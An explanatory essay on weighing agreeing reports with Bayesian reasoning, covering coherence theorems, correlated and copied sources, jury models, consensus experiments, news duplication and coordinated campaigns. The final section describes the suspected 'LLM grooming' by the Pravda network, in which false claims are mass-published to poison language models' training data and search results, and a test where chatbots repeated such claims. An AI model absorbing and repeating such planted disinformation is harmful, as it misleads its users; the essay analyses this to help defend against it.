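In Olsson's model, each witness is reliable with probability c. A reliable witness always tells the truth, and an unreliable one asserts the claim with a probability equal to its prior, h, whether or not it is true. The last assumption sounds odd, but Schubert and Olsson (2012), in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, explain it with a police line-up. Suppose that each of twenty suspects is equally likely to be guilty. An unreliable witness who points at random picks any given suspect one time in twenty, which is also the probability that this suspect is guilty. If both witnesses assert the claim, its probability becomes

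(h + c(1 − h))² / (h + c²(1 − h))

The table gives the probability that a suspect is guilty after both witnesses have picked that suspect.

| Suspects in the line-up | Prior | Each witness has a 20% chance of being reliable | Each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 33% | 60% | 89% |
| 6 | 17% | 56% | 91% |
| 20 | 5% | 65% | 96% |

In a longer line-up, each suspect is less likely to be guilty at the start, but two guessing witnesses are also less likely to pick the same person. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be guessing. If each witness has a 20% chance of being reliable, a suspect they agree on is more likely to be guilty in a line-up of two than in a line-up of twenty. If the chance is 50%, the suspect is more likely to be guilty in the line-up of twenty.

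The Shogenji score for two witnesses who agree is 1/h, which here is the number of suspects, so it ranks the line-up of twenty above the line-up of two in both columns. That ranking is wrong in the first column, and a measure that gave the opposite ranking would be wrong in the second.

Olsson's proof extends this to every measure. Both witnesses make the same claim, so a score that depends only on the probabilities of claims can depend only on h. For any fixed c, the final probability falls as h rises from 0 to c/(1 + c), and then rises. Suppose a measure gives different scores to two priors below one half.

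1. If the smaller prior has the higher score, choose a c so small that the lowest point lies below both priors. The final probability is then higher for the larger prior, which has the lower score.
2. If the larger prior has the higher score, choose a c so close to 1 that the lowest point lies above both priors. The final probability is then higher for the smaller prior.

The measure fails in both cases. A similar argument covers priors of one half and above. A measure can avoid failure only by giving every such agreement the same score. The overlap measure does this, so the theorem does not rule it out, but its score is 1 both for a claim that ends up 56% probable and for one that ends up 96% probable.

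Neither theorem implies the other. Olsson lets the prior probability of the claims vary, whereas Bovens and Hartmann hold it fixed. Olsson's theorem also relies on a particular definition of equally reliable witnesses. Meijs and Douven suspect that both results may be artefacts of their definitions of reliability.

The suspicion is partly justified in Olsson's case, because his reversal depends on the likelihood ratio differing between the two line-ups. When each witness has a 20% chance of being reliable, an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the line-up of two but 6 in the line-up of twenty. If the ratios were equal, the claim with the higher prior would always end up more probable. But Bovens and Hartmann hold the likelihood ratio fixed, and the ranking of their sets still reverses. A reader who is unsure whether a source knows anything is also closer to Olsson's situation than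 to one in which the ratio is known.

### What "other things being equal" should include

Meijs and Douven accept that Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions lead to real counterexamples, and they give one that needs no measure of coherence. Their first set of claims is that this chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday. Their second is that this bird is black, that it is a crow and that it has a lifelong mate. The second set is obviously more coherent, but with suitable priors that make both sets equally likely to be entirely true, the first becomes more probable at some levels of source reliability.

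Meijs and Douven object to what Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed, which includes, among other things, the prior probability that all the claims are true together. They would instead fix the prior of each claim separately, and coherence would then account for how far the claims tend to be true together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jonah Schupbach also challenges the choice of what to hold fixed, and such a challenge is perhaps the least problematic way to dispute the theorems' premises.

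The change disqualifies Bovens and Hartmann's example, in which the average prior of a claim is 28% in the first set and 42% in the second. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample that remains valid after the change, but constructing one isn't hard. In both sets below, each claim has a prior of 30%.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | P* at r = 0.9 | P* at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
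| Supporting claims | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Conflicting claims | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

If the false claims are spread evenly, learning that one claim is true raises the probability of each of the others from 30% to 67% in the first set and lowers it to 22% in the second. The second set is hard to call more coherent, yet with good sources it is the more probable of the two. If good sources mislead, it is most likely because one of them is wrong. "One false" starts out three times as probable as "all true" in the first set, but only equally probable in the second.

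*Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* proposes a stricter rule, which holds fixed both the prior of each claim and the prior probability that all of them are true. Huemer writes that the theorem can then no longer be proved. This is correct for sets of three claims, because the order of two sets that match in these respects does not change with r. With four claims, the order can still reverse. Suppose the prior probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four false claims are 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.20 in one set, and 0.05, 0.05, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.45 in another. If each claim is equally likely to be among the false ones, every claim in both sets has a prior of 30%. At r = 0.9 the first set has a posterior probability of 82% and the second 85%, but at r = 0.5 the first has 25% and the second 24%.

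Fixing the probability of each pair of claims as well would rule out this example. But the more a rule holds fixed, the less coherence can vary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that coherence may then be truth-conducive merely by definition. Such a rule would also have little practical use, because someone choosing between two stories can seldom make the priors of their parts match.

### Rejecting the other assumptions

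Huemer also rejects conditional independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Gregory Wheeler questions it too. Huemer's weaker condition is that a second witness is more likely to agree with the first if the claim is true than if it is false. This condition helps less here than it did for worthless reports. Olsson's two witnesses already satisfy it, as do any two conditionally independent witnesses whose reports have some value, so the counterexamples remain. To escape the theorem this way, a coherentist would need a condition that excludes independent witnesses, who were supposed to be the favourable case.

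A more promising approach is to challenge the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports claim. Huemer compares two witnesses who independently assert a claim with one witness who asserts it twice. The reports have the same content in both cases, but coherence seems to justify belief only in the first.

Schubert and Olsson reach a similar conclusion from reports about other reports. Suppose that two witnesses say that Jones did it, a third says that the first witness is reliable, and a fourth says that the second is. These four statements seem to support one another strongly. But if nobody knew who had accused Jones, the statement that the first witness is reliable would have no bearing on Jones's guilt. How well the statements fit together therefore depends partly on who made which report. Schubert and Olsson take this to limit the scope of the impossibility theorems, which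 cover only scores based on content.

Under this reply, readers can no longer judge coherence from the claims alone. They must know who said what, and how much each person's assertion should affect their confidence. Coherence was attractive because it seemed to offer help to people who lack that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related worry, that giving up the link to content would save coherentism but take away most of its significance.

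Some philosophers would measure coherence without probabilities. In Paul Thagard's theory, claims cohere if, for example, one explains another, and the task is to accept and reject claims so as to satisfy as many of these connections as possible. Olsson doubts that this avoids the problem. He points out that Thagard has shown that translating between his framework and the probabilistic one is possible in principle, though not simple, and has said that it is unclear how to define a degree of coherence for a group of claims. Olsson offers these points only as a reason to expect the same difficulty, not as a proof.

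### Coherence as a rule of thumb

The theorems show that every informative measure sometimes fails, but not how often, and a rule that sometimes fails can still be useful. Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, argues that coherence can indicate probability without being an infallible guide to it, and tests this with computer simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the results show that higher coherence usually goes with higher probability for almost all the established measures, although some measures do better than others.

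In *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008), Angere compared several measures of coherence as rules of thumb for people with partial knowledge. When people know very little, all the measures work about equally well, and so does the prior probability that all the claims are true, which takes no account of how the claims fit together. The measures differ more as people learn more. This is a qualified success for coherence, because when people know least and most need a rule of thumb, a sophisticated measure has little advantage over judging how plausible the whole story was at the start.

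Hartmann and Trpin argue that philosophers should choose between measures of coherence by how well they identify sets of true claims, not by whether they satisfy abstract principles. They propose dividing the overlap of a set by the overlap it would have if its claims were unrelated, and report that this measure identifies true sets better than competing measures do. Olsson's theorem still applies to it. When two witnesses pick the same suspect, the score is 3 in a line-up of two and 39 in a line-up of twenty, so it is misleading in the same way as the Shogenji measure when the witnesses are probably guessing.

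A measure's success rate also depends on the cases counted. A simulation can draw cases at random, but people who invent stories try to make them fit. Trpin and Justin simulated agents who could ignore evidence that would reduce the coherence of their beliefs. In noisy environments, this filter protected the agents from random misinformation and so made their beliefs more stable. Random errors tend to clash with what an agent already believes, so a coherence filter can catch them, but it would let through a false report written to fit those beliefs.

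Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, suggest that coherence can be a sign that the sources are reliable, which is a separate question from whether their claims are true. In the line-ups, a single accusation doesn't change the probability that a witness is reliable, because reliable and unreliable witnesses are equally likely to pick any given suspect. If a second witness picks the same suspect, both witnesses are more likely to be reliable.

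| Suspects in the line-up | Chance that a witness is reliable, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 60% |
| 20 | 55% | 91% |

Here the more striking agreement is the better sign in both columns, and the Shogenji measure ranks the line-ups correctly. When the starting chance is 20%, agreement on one of twenty suspects is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable than agreement on one of two, but the suspect they agree on is less likely to be guilty than in the line-up of two.

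This result does not hold in general either. Schubert (2012) proved in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?* that no measure of coherence, including Shogenji's, is a sign of reliability in every case. The positive results cover restricted situations such as the line-up, so anyone relying on them first needs to check that they cover the situation at hand.

### Ranking claims by how well they fit

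Suppose a computer system has to choose between two accounts of an event, each made up of three claims from three independent sources, and the claims have the prior probabilities in Bovens and Hartmann's table. The system scores each account by how well its claims fit together and picks the one with the higher score. If the scores do not depend on how reliable the sources are, the system always picks the same account. But the account that is more likely to be true changes when the sources' likelihood ratio passes 5, so no fixed score picks the right one at every level of reliability.

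The system's designers also cannot solve this by using one score for sources above a ratio of 5 and another for those below it, because the sets of supporting and conflicting claims change places at a ratio of about 6.4, and other sets do so at other ratios. The system would have to estimate how reliable the sources are and how probable each combination of claims was beforehand. It could then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each account directly, without the coherence score.

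## What copies and shared origins are worth as evidence

The three witnesses who raised the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 86% were independent. Suppose instead that only the first witness knows anything about the crime, and the other two repeat whatever name the first one gives. The other two reports are then copies, meaning that they repeat an earlier report, word for word or in new words, without adding an observation.

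Once the first witness has named Smith, the other two are certain to name him too, whether or not he is guilty. Each copied report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as the tenth web page did when its editor copied the first. The probability that Smith did it is 30% after the first report and stays there after the other two. A reader who arrives at 86% has double counted by treating reports with a shared origin as if they were independent.

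A source that repeats only some claims can be worthless in the same way. If a website reprints half of the rumours it finds, regardless of whether they are true, it repeats true and false rumours with the same probability, 50%, so its ratio is also 1.

Readers often don't know whether a report is a copy, and even a small chance of copying greatly reduces what agreement is worth. Suppose the second witness has a 10% chance of copying the first and is otherwise independent. If Smith is guilty, the second witness names him with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. If he is innocent, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.078, or 17%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.18, compared with 3.86 if the witnesses were certain to be independent.

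| Chance that the second witness is copying | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability of guilt after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.86 | 62% |
| 10% | 2.18 | 48% |
| 50% | 1.21 | 34% |
| 100% | 1 | 30% |

Copying makes shared mistakes common, so a suspicion of copying weakens the evidence from striking agreement more than from ordinary agreement. With a hundred suspects, a second matching report has a likelihood ratio of 42 if the witnesses are certainly independent, but only 3.5 if there is a 10% chance of copying.

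### The effective number of sources

Many sources that share an origin also add something of their own. Suppose ten engineers each estimate the length of a bridge from the same survey. The survey contains an error, which all ten inherit, and each engineer adds a separate error in reading it. Averaging the ten estimates cancels out much of the reading error but none of the survey's error.

Let v be the variance of one engineer's estimate, meaning its average squared error, and let ρ be the fraction of v that comes from the survey. This fraction is also the correlation between any two engineers' errors. The average of k estimates then has a variance of

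ρv + (1 − ρ)v / k

The average of n independent estimates of the same quality would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of sources, which is how many independent sources would carry the same evidence as the k dependent ones:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As the number of sources grows, the effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so no number of sources with this correlation is worth more than two independent ones.

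| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Even weak dependence between sources greatly reduces how much evidence a large group provides. At a correlation of 0.1, two sources are worth almost as much as two independent ones, but a hundred are worth only as much as nine independent ones.

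The formula is an old one from survey statistics. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives it for reports that share an origin and notes that it is exact only if the errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. Bara also considers readers who tend to misread the origin in the same way. Suppose the survey error and the reading error are equally large, so ρ is 0.5. If the engineers also share half of their reading error because they trained at the same school, ρ rises to 0.75 and the limit falls from 2 to 1.33. Bara was thinking of AI agents that run on the same underlying model, and found shared errors of this kind in an experiment with one such model.

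In practice, ρ is hard to estimate because it measures how correlated the sources' errors are, and estimating that requires cases where the truth is known. The rate of agreement isn't enough, since two excellent independent sources agree almost all the time because both are right.

### Exact weights for yes-or-no reports

The engineers' reports are numbers, which can be averaged. For yes-or-no reports, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculated exactly what several reports from one source are worth, to test whether language models should follow an instruction to count each source once.

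Their generator, a procedure that produces artificial evidence, works in three steps:

1. It picks a hidden answer, yes or no.
2. It gives each of two sources a reading of that answer. The reading is correct with probability a, independently for the two sources.
3. It produces three reports from each source. A report states its source's reading, except that with probability e it flips to the opposite. The flips are independent of each other.

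Mistakes can therefore arise in the reading, which affects all three reports, or in a single report. Shao and colleagues chose a and e to keep each report's accuracy at 65% while varying the dependence, which is the correlation between whether one report from a source is correct and whether another from that source is. At a dependence of 0, the reading is always right, and mistakes arise only in individual reports. At 1, the reports never flip, so all three are copies of a reading that is right 65% of the time.

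One independent report of this quality multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The table gives such a report a weight of 1, so reports with a combined weight of 2 multiply the odds by 1.86 twice.

| Dependence | Reading correct (a) | Report flips (e) | Second agreeing report adds | Third adds | Weight of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 |
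| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

Reports from one source can never be stronger evidence than the source's own reading, because at best they reveal what that reading was. At a dependence of 0.3, the reading is right 75% of the time, which limits the reports' combined weight to 1.77. Three agreeing reports reach 1.70, so a thousand more would add almost nothing. At a dependence of 0.6, the limit is 1.28.

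The formula for the effective number gives similar values for three reports, 1.875 and 1.364. For large numbers of agreeing reports, its values are too high here, approaching limits of 3.33 and 1.67. It is better to treat the formula as a rough guide when the reports are not numerical estimates.

If one source produces two reports for yes and one for no, together they are worth exactly one report for yes at every level of dependence below 1. The no cancels one yes, and the other yes keeps its usual weight. Dependence therefore reduces the value of reports only when they agree.

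Counting every report is correct only when dependence is 0, and counting each source once is fully correct only when it is 1. In between, the first rule overstates the evidence from agreeing reports and the second ignores some of it.

### Juries that share their evidence

Under Condorcet's assumptions, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, argue that real juries do not meet these assumptions, because all the jurors rely on the same evidence presented in court instead of each observing the crime. For example, if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, that hair could mislead every juror.

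If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote "not guilty" too. The votes are therefore not conditionally independent given the defendant's guilt.

In Dietrich and List's model, jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, rather than given the truth. Each juror agrees more than half the time with an ideal observer, who does not know the truth but interprets the evidence in the best possible way. The evidence is misleading if it would lead the ideal observer to the wrong verdict.

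They prove that as the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The figures in the table are for jurors who each interpret the evidence correctly 60% of the time, and those in the last column are for shared evidence that is misleading 10% of the time.

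| Jurors | Majority right, separate evidence that is never misleading | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

Larger juries still help, but only because they interpret the evidence better, so they do harm when the evidence is misleading. In that case, a single juror has a 40% chance of misreading the evidence and so reaching the right verdict, while the majority of a 101-person jury has only a 2% chance.

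Unanimous verdicts have the same limit. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote, and all twelve jurors vote "guilty". If each juror had separate evidence, the probability of guilt would be 99.2%. If they shared evidence that is misleading 10% of the time, the probability would be 89.4%, and adding jurors could raise it only to 90%. Dietrich and List point out that if a court requires more than the limit, say 95%, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction.

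Earlier models of dependent voters gave less pessimistic results. In some, opinion leaders influence other jurors, but the majority still becomes certain to be right as jurors are added, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated. Each vote in those models still has its own connection to the truth. When every vote depends on one body of evidence, only new evidence can raise the limit on the majority's accuracy.

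### Do followers count?

Philosophers have disagreed about whether people who take an opinion from someone else add any evidence for it. Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, in the same 2001 article as the calculation for two agreeing experts used earlier to value the tenth web page. Goldman called such a follower a non-discriminating reflector, someone who is as likely to share the guru's opinion when it is false as when it is true. The likelihood ratio of the follower's agreement is then 1, so even a thousand such followers add no evidence to the guru's own opinion.

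Goldman did not require followers to investigate everything from the beginning. Suppose the first witness accuses Smith, and a second person, who had no suspicion of their own, checks Smith's alibi and repeats the accusation only if the alibi fails. The alibi fails 90% of the time if Smith is guilty and 50% of the time if he is innocent. The repeated accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 44%. The second report is still evidence, even though it depends on the first, without which the second person would have had nothing to check.

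This follower's silence is evidence too. If the alibi holds and the follower says nothing, the probability of guilt falls to 8%. Readers of published reports rarely notice such silences. If ten people separately make such a check, at least one will almost certainly repeat the accusation even if Smith is innocent. A reader who learns only that somebody checked and confirmed the accusation therefore has almost no new evidence of guilt.

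In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady argued against Goldman that followers often choose whom to follow, and that their choice can be evidence that the person is reliable, even if they never examine the claim itself. Suppose the first witness names Smith, and is equally likely to be a good witness, who names the culprit 50% of the time, or a poor one, who does so 10% of the time. The probability that Smith is guilty is then 30%. A follower who knows the witness's record would repeat a good witness's accusation 80% of the time and a poor witness's 40% of the time. If the follower repeats the accusation, the probability that the witness is good rises from one half to two thirds, and the probability of guilt rises to 37%.

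Coady's point is correct, but the gain is limited. Any number of followers of this kind can only show that the witness is good, so they cannot raise the probability of guilt above 50%. If the reader already knows how good the witness is, the followers add nothing.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), argued that Goldman's followers are a poor model of real people who rely on others. People can take a belief from someone else and still assess how reliable that person is, watch for signs that the belief is wrong and take responsibility for holding it. Lackey called this autonomous dependence and thought the number of such believers matters. By Bayes' rule, this watchfulness has value as evidence only if it makes people more likely to reject false claims than true ones. If they all rely on the same newspaper to learn of errors, their checks are not independent either.

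In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett proposed judging agreement by whether it could have been expected in advance. If it was certain beforehand that twenty thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is worth only as much as one thinker's belief. Bayes' rule supports this, because agreement that was certain in advance has a likelihood ratio of 1.

This test works only when agreement is certain. Otherwise, how predictable the agreement is doesn't measure its value as evidence. Two independent experts who are each right 99% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree 98% of the time, yet the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 99. Agreement from the website that reprints half of all rumours is much less predictable, but it is worthless as evidence.

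Goldman's formula can cover all of these cases. Much of the dispute is about how often actual followers check claims or choose their sources well, which no formula can settle.

### What the reports alone can reveal

Bara proves two general results about reports and their origins. The first is that if several writers produce reports from one document and use no other information about the question, their reports together contain no more information about the truth than the document does.

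Information here means mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result follows from a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. Anyone who has the document could write the same reports, using dice to imitate the writers' random mistakes. The dice add no information about the truth, so the reports can't hold more of it than the document does.

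Later reports can still be useful under this result, because a first summary may omit half of what matters and a second may supply it. The result also holds only if the writers use nothing but the document. Bara points out that a language model asked only to reword a report may correct it using what it learned in training, which makes its training a second origin.

Bara also shows that a reader cannot in general tell from the reports alone whether they are copies. The proof compares two worlds in which the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no and the first report is correct 70% of the time.

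- In the first world, the second report is an exact copy of the first.
- In the second world, the second report comes from an independent source that is also correct 70% of the time.

Suppose both reports say yes. In the first world, the probability that the answer is yes is 70%. In the second, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. The reader sees the same two reports in both worlds and so must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 77.2%, halfway between the correct values, is off by about 7.2 percentage points in each world. Any other estimate is further off in at least one of them. Choosing the estimate at random does not help on average.

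Therefore, no method that looks only at the reports can always ignore copies and also always give independent agreement its full weight. Knowing how reliable each source is doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the reader knows this.

The proof does allow a reader to do well on average. Someone who thinks the two worlds are equally likely before reading should give "yes" a probability of 75%. This is closer to the value for copies, since copies always agree while independent sources sometimes don't. But the 75% depends on how common copying is, which the reader has to learn from somewhere other than the two reports.

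Longer reports offer more clues about their origins. Two pages with the same unusual mistake or odd sentence probably share an origin. Bara accepts that similarity can be evidence of this but denies that it can be a reliable test. Two people who look at the same plaque on a bridge may write identical sentences, and someone can rewrite an article in entirely different words.

### How people treat shared origins

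People often count copies as separate evidence, though how often depends on the task. In the best-known experiments, from *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), three groups of 80 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. The first group read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article. The second read the same five articles, except that all four positive ones cited the same expert. The third read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

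Compared with a single positive article, four articles citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points, and four articles citing one expert raised it by 13 points. The two-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants were good at picking out the experts they had read about, so they had not simply missed the names. Four more experiments, each with 240 new participants, varied the design.

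| Experiment | Increase with four origins | Increase with one shared origin |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Articles on Japan, with participants naming the experts before rating | 14 | 11 |
| Articles on Japan, only participants who had said that different experts are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

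In the fourth experiment, participants first considered in the abstract whether articles would be more believable with different primary sources or the same one. Half chose different sources, 16% chose the same source, and 33% saw no difference. When those who chose different sources read the articles, the difference in their responses to the two kinds was still not statistically significant. But each group had only about 40 such people, so the six-point gap might be real.

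The bear experiment shows that people can discount a shared origin. Its sources were students who said they had or had not seen a bear on campus. Participants were hardly more confident when they read four articles that relied on the same student than when they read one article. Yousif and colleagues conclude that people do not simply count articles, and that the illusion is strongest for questions that nobody can settle just by looking.

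Some of the extra confidence in the other experiments may be reasonable. If four journalists consult the same economist, that economist may be unusually good, as in Coady's argument about followers. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in the second experiment to make this inference less plausible, but they acknowledge that students might also choose the most persuasive source. They also put the same six facts in every positive essay, so the extra essays added no new arguments.

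Participants may also have doubted that the four experts were independent, since economists often use the same statistics. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a study by Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues in which the illusion shrank when participants learned how the original sources had used evidence. On this account, people give too little credit to independent experts as well as too much to repetition.

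Later studies have found that people distinguish between the two kinds of agreement, but often only slightly. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), Manikya Alister and colleagues showed 78 American adults mock social-media posts about 60 real-world claims. Almost all participants moved towards the majority view. On average, independent sources persuaded them a little more than shared ones, but only 23% consistently preferred independent sources.

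The number of reports also matters. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed participants one post for and one against genetically modified crops, then nine more in favour, three at a time. Some participants saw a different expert cited in each post, while others saw the same expert cited in all the supporting posts. Confidence rose in both groups after the first three additional posts. It then levelled off among those who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise among those who saw new ones. The analysis included 132 people, and a second experiment with 146 people found a similar pattern for posts against the crops.

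The levelling off resembles the curve for the effective number of sources, but it comes late. If the later posts are pure copies, confidence should stop rising after the first post. Both experiments excluded people who failed checks on whether they remembered the experts and posts, so the results apply to readers who paid attention.

In all these studies, it is hard to say exactly how confident a reader should have been. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, avoided this problem by using numbers. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from computer reports. Four computers, A to D, made independent estimates of equal quality. Participants saw A's estimate directly but saw the others only through intermediaries, which reported the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

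Suppose that A's estimate is 100 and the other three are 60. The participant sees 100, 80, 80 and 80. Averaging these numbers gives 85, but A's estimate is included in all four. Since the participant knows A's estimate and how the intermediaries work, the participant can recover the three estimates of 60 and calculate the correct average, 70.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant's naivety from 0, for the correct answer, to 1, for the simple average. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping reports, which in this example would mean an answer of about 80. Among 47 others who received the same information without the overlap, the median was 0.05. In a higher-stakes version, where average earnings were almost twice as high, the median with overlap was still 0.65.

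In a simpler version of the same problem, the median fell to 0.00. Most people could therefore do the arithmetic, but many did not think to look for the overlap in the more complicated version. Directing their attention to the overlap and the original estimates also brought their answers much closer to the correct ones.

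## Copied and coordinated content online

Shared origins are common in ordinary news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) took a random sample of 200,000 English articles from CC-News, a public archive. The articles were from 6,877 outlets and dated from 2017 to 2019. Using a computer program, they found that 37,705 of the articles (18.9%) had a near-copy at another outlet.

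The program split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping sequences of five words. Two articles from different outlets counted as near-copies if they shared at least about 60% of the sequences that appeared in either.

The true share is probably higher. The sample held about 28% of the archive, so if an article had only one copy in the archive, there was about a 28% chance that the copy was also in the sample. The program also misses reworded copies.

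To see where the copies came from, Metales and colleagues classified 150 of the pairs that the program had found.

| Why the two articles matched | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets belonged to one owner and shared content | 40 |
| Both outlets had licensed other content, such as the same column | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
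| One site republished another outlet's article | 1 |
| The program made an error | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. To check them, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, including some that the program had not matched. They always agreed with each other on whether one text depended on the other or on a shared source. The program's errors came from standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Removing lines that occurred in many articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97% and left the overall figure at 18.9%.

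A careful reader who discounted reprints carrying an agency's name would catch only 52 of the 123 real copies. Readers would need to know who owns each newspaper to recognise the next largest group.

The copies formed 12,243 groups, averaging about three articles each. Most groups involved only two outlets, but 165 involved between 11 and 50. Counting each group once would shrink the 200,000 articles by only 13%, but copying greatly inflates the number of reports of certain stories. Someone who searches for a claim from one of the largest groups could find a full page of results, all from the same origin.

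### Why unanimous reports can lower belief

Copies of a report add no evidence for its claim, but they don't weaken the original report as evidence. In a coordinated campaign, separate sources arrange to push the same claim, so the first report may also provide no evidence. Even a small chance of such coordination can make agreement count against a claim.

Consider again the ten suspects and their independent witnesses, who are each right 30% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone has arranged for every witness to accuse Smith, whether or not he is guilty. The probability that k witnesses all name Smith is then

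0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ᵏ if he is guilty

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.7/9)ᵏ if he is innocent

For one witness, these probabilities are 0.335 and 0.124. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.7, which raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 23%.

| Witnesses who all name Smith | Probability of guilt if no campaign is possible | Probability of guilt with a 5% chance of a campaign | Probability that there is a campaign |
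|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23% | 34% |
| 2 | 62% | 21% | 78% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | 94% |
| 5 | 99% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 10% | over 99.9% |

Even if Smith is guilty, three independent witnesses this unreliable would all name him only 2.7% of the time, whereas a campaign would always produce three accusations. Each new accusation makes Smith's guilt more likely if the witnesses are independent, but it also makes independence less likely. Here the second effect is stronger from the second witness onwards. After many accusations a campaign is almost certain, and since it would have accused Smith whether or not he was guilty, the probability of guilt falls back towards 10%.

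A dissenting witness can therefore strengthen the case against Smith. Suppose three witnesses have named him and a fourth names Brown. If a campaign would have controlled all four witnesses, the fourth accusation rules out a campaign. The probability of Smith's guilt then rises from 14% to 83%.

The probability of guilt starts to fall later if a campaign is less likely. If the initial chance of a campaign is 0.1%, the probability of guilt rises to 68% after three accusations but falls to 28% after five.

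Better witnesses would agree more often without a campaign, so their agreement would be less suspicious. If witnesses are right 99% of the time and there is a 5% chance of a campaign, the probability of guilt is 68% after one accusation and still 67% after ten, but it can never exceed 69%. Even if Smith is innocent, there is at least a 5% chance of seeing the accusations, so their likelihood ratio cannot be higher than 1/0.05, or 20. To become more than 69% confident, a reader would need evidence that there is no campaign, or evidence that a campaign could not have produced.

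In *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They found that even a very small chance of a failure affecting all the evidence at once makes high confidence hard to reach.

A campaign can fill its own websites but usually cannot stop other people from contradicting them, so it is most likely to produce unanimous reports on topics that nobody else writes about.

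### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign to influence language models is a network of about 150 websites called Pravda. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. These articles are copies if NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, is right that Pravda writes nothing itself and collects material from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

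Critics of the network suspect it of "LLM grooming", which means publishing false claims in bulk so that language models will absorb them in training or find them through search. There is some evidence that Russian organisations intend to do this. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes leaked documents about a different organisation, the Russia-based Social Design Agency. The documents set out a plan to create tens of thousands of clone websites, partly to shape models' answers, but the existence of the plan does not show that it worked.

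In March 2025, NewsGuard published a test of ten leading chatbots on false claims that a Russian fake news network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

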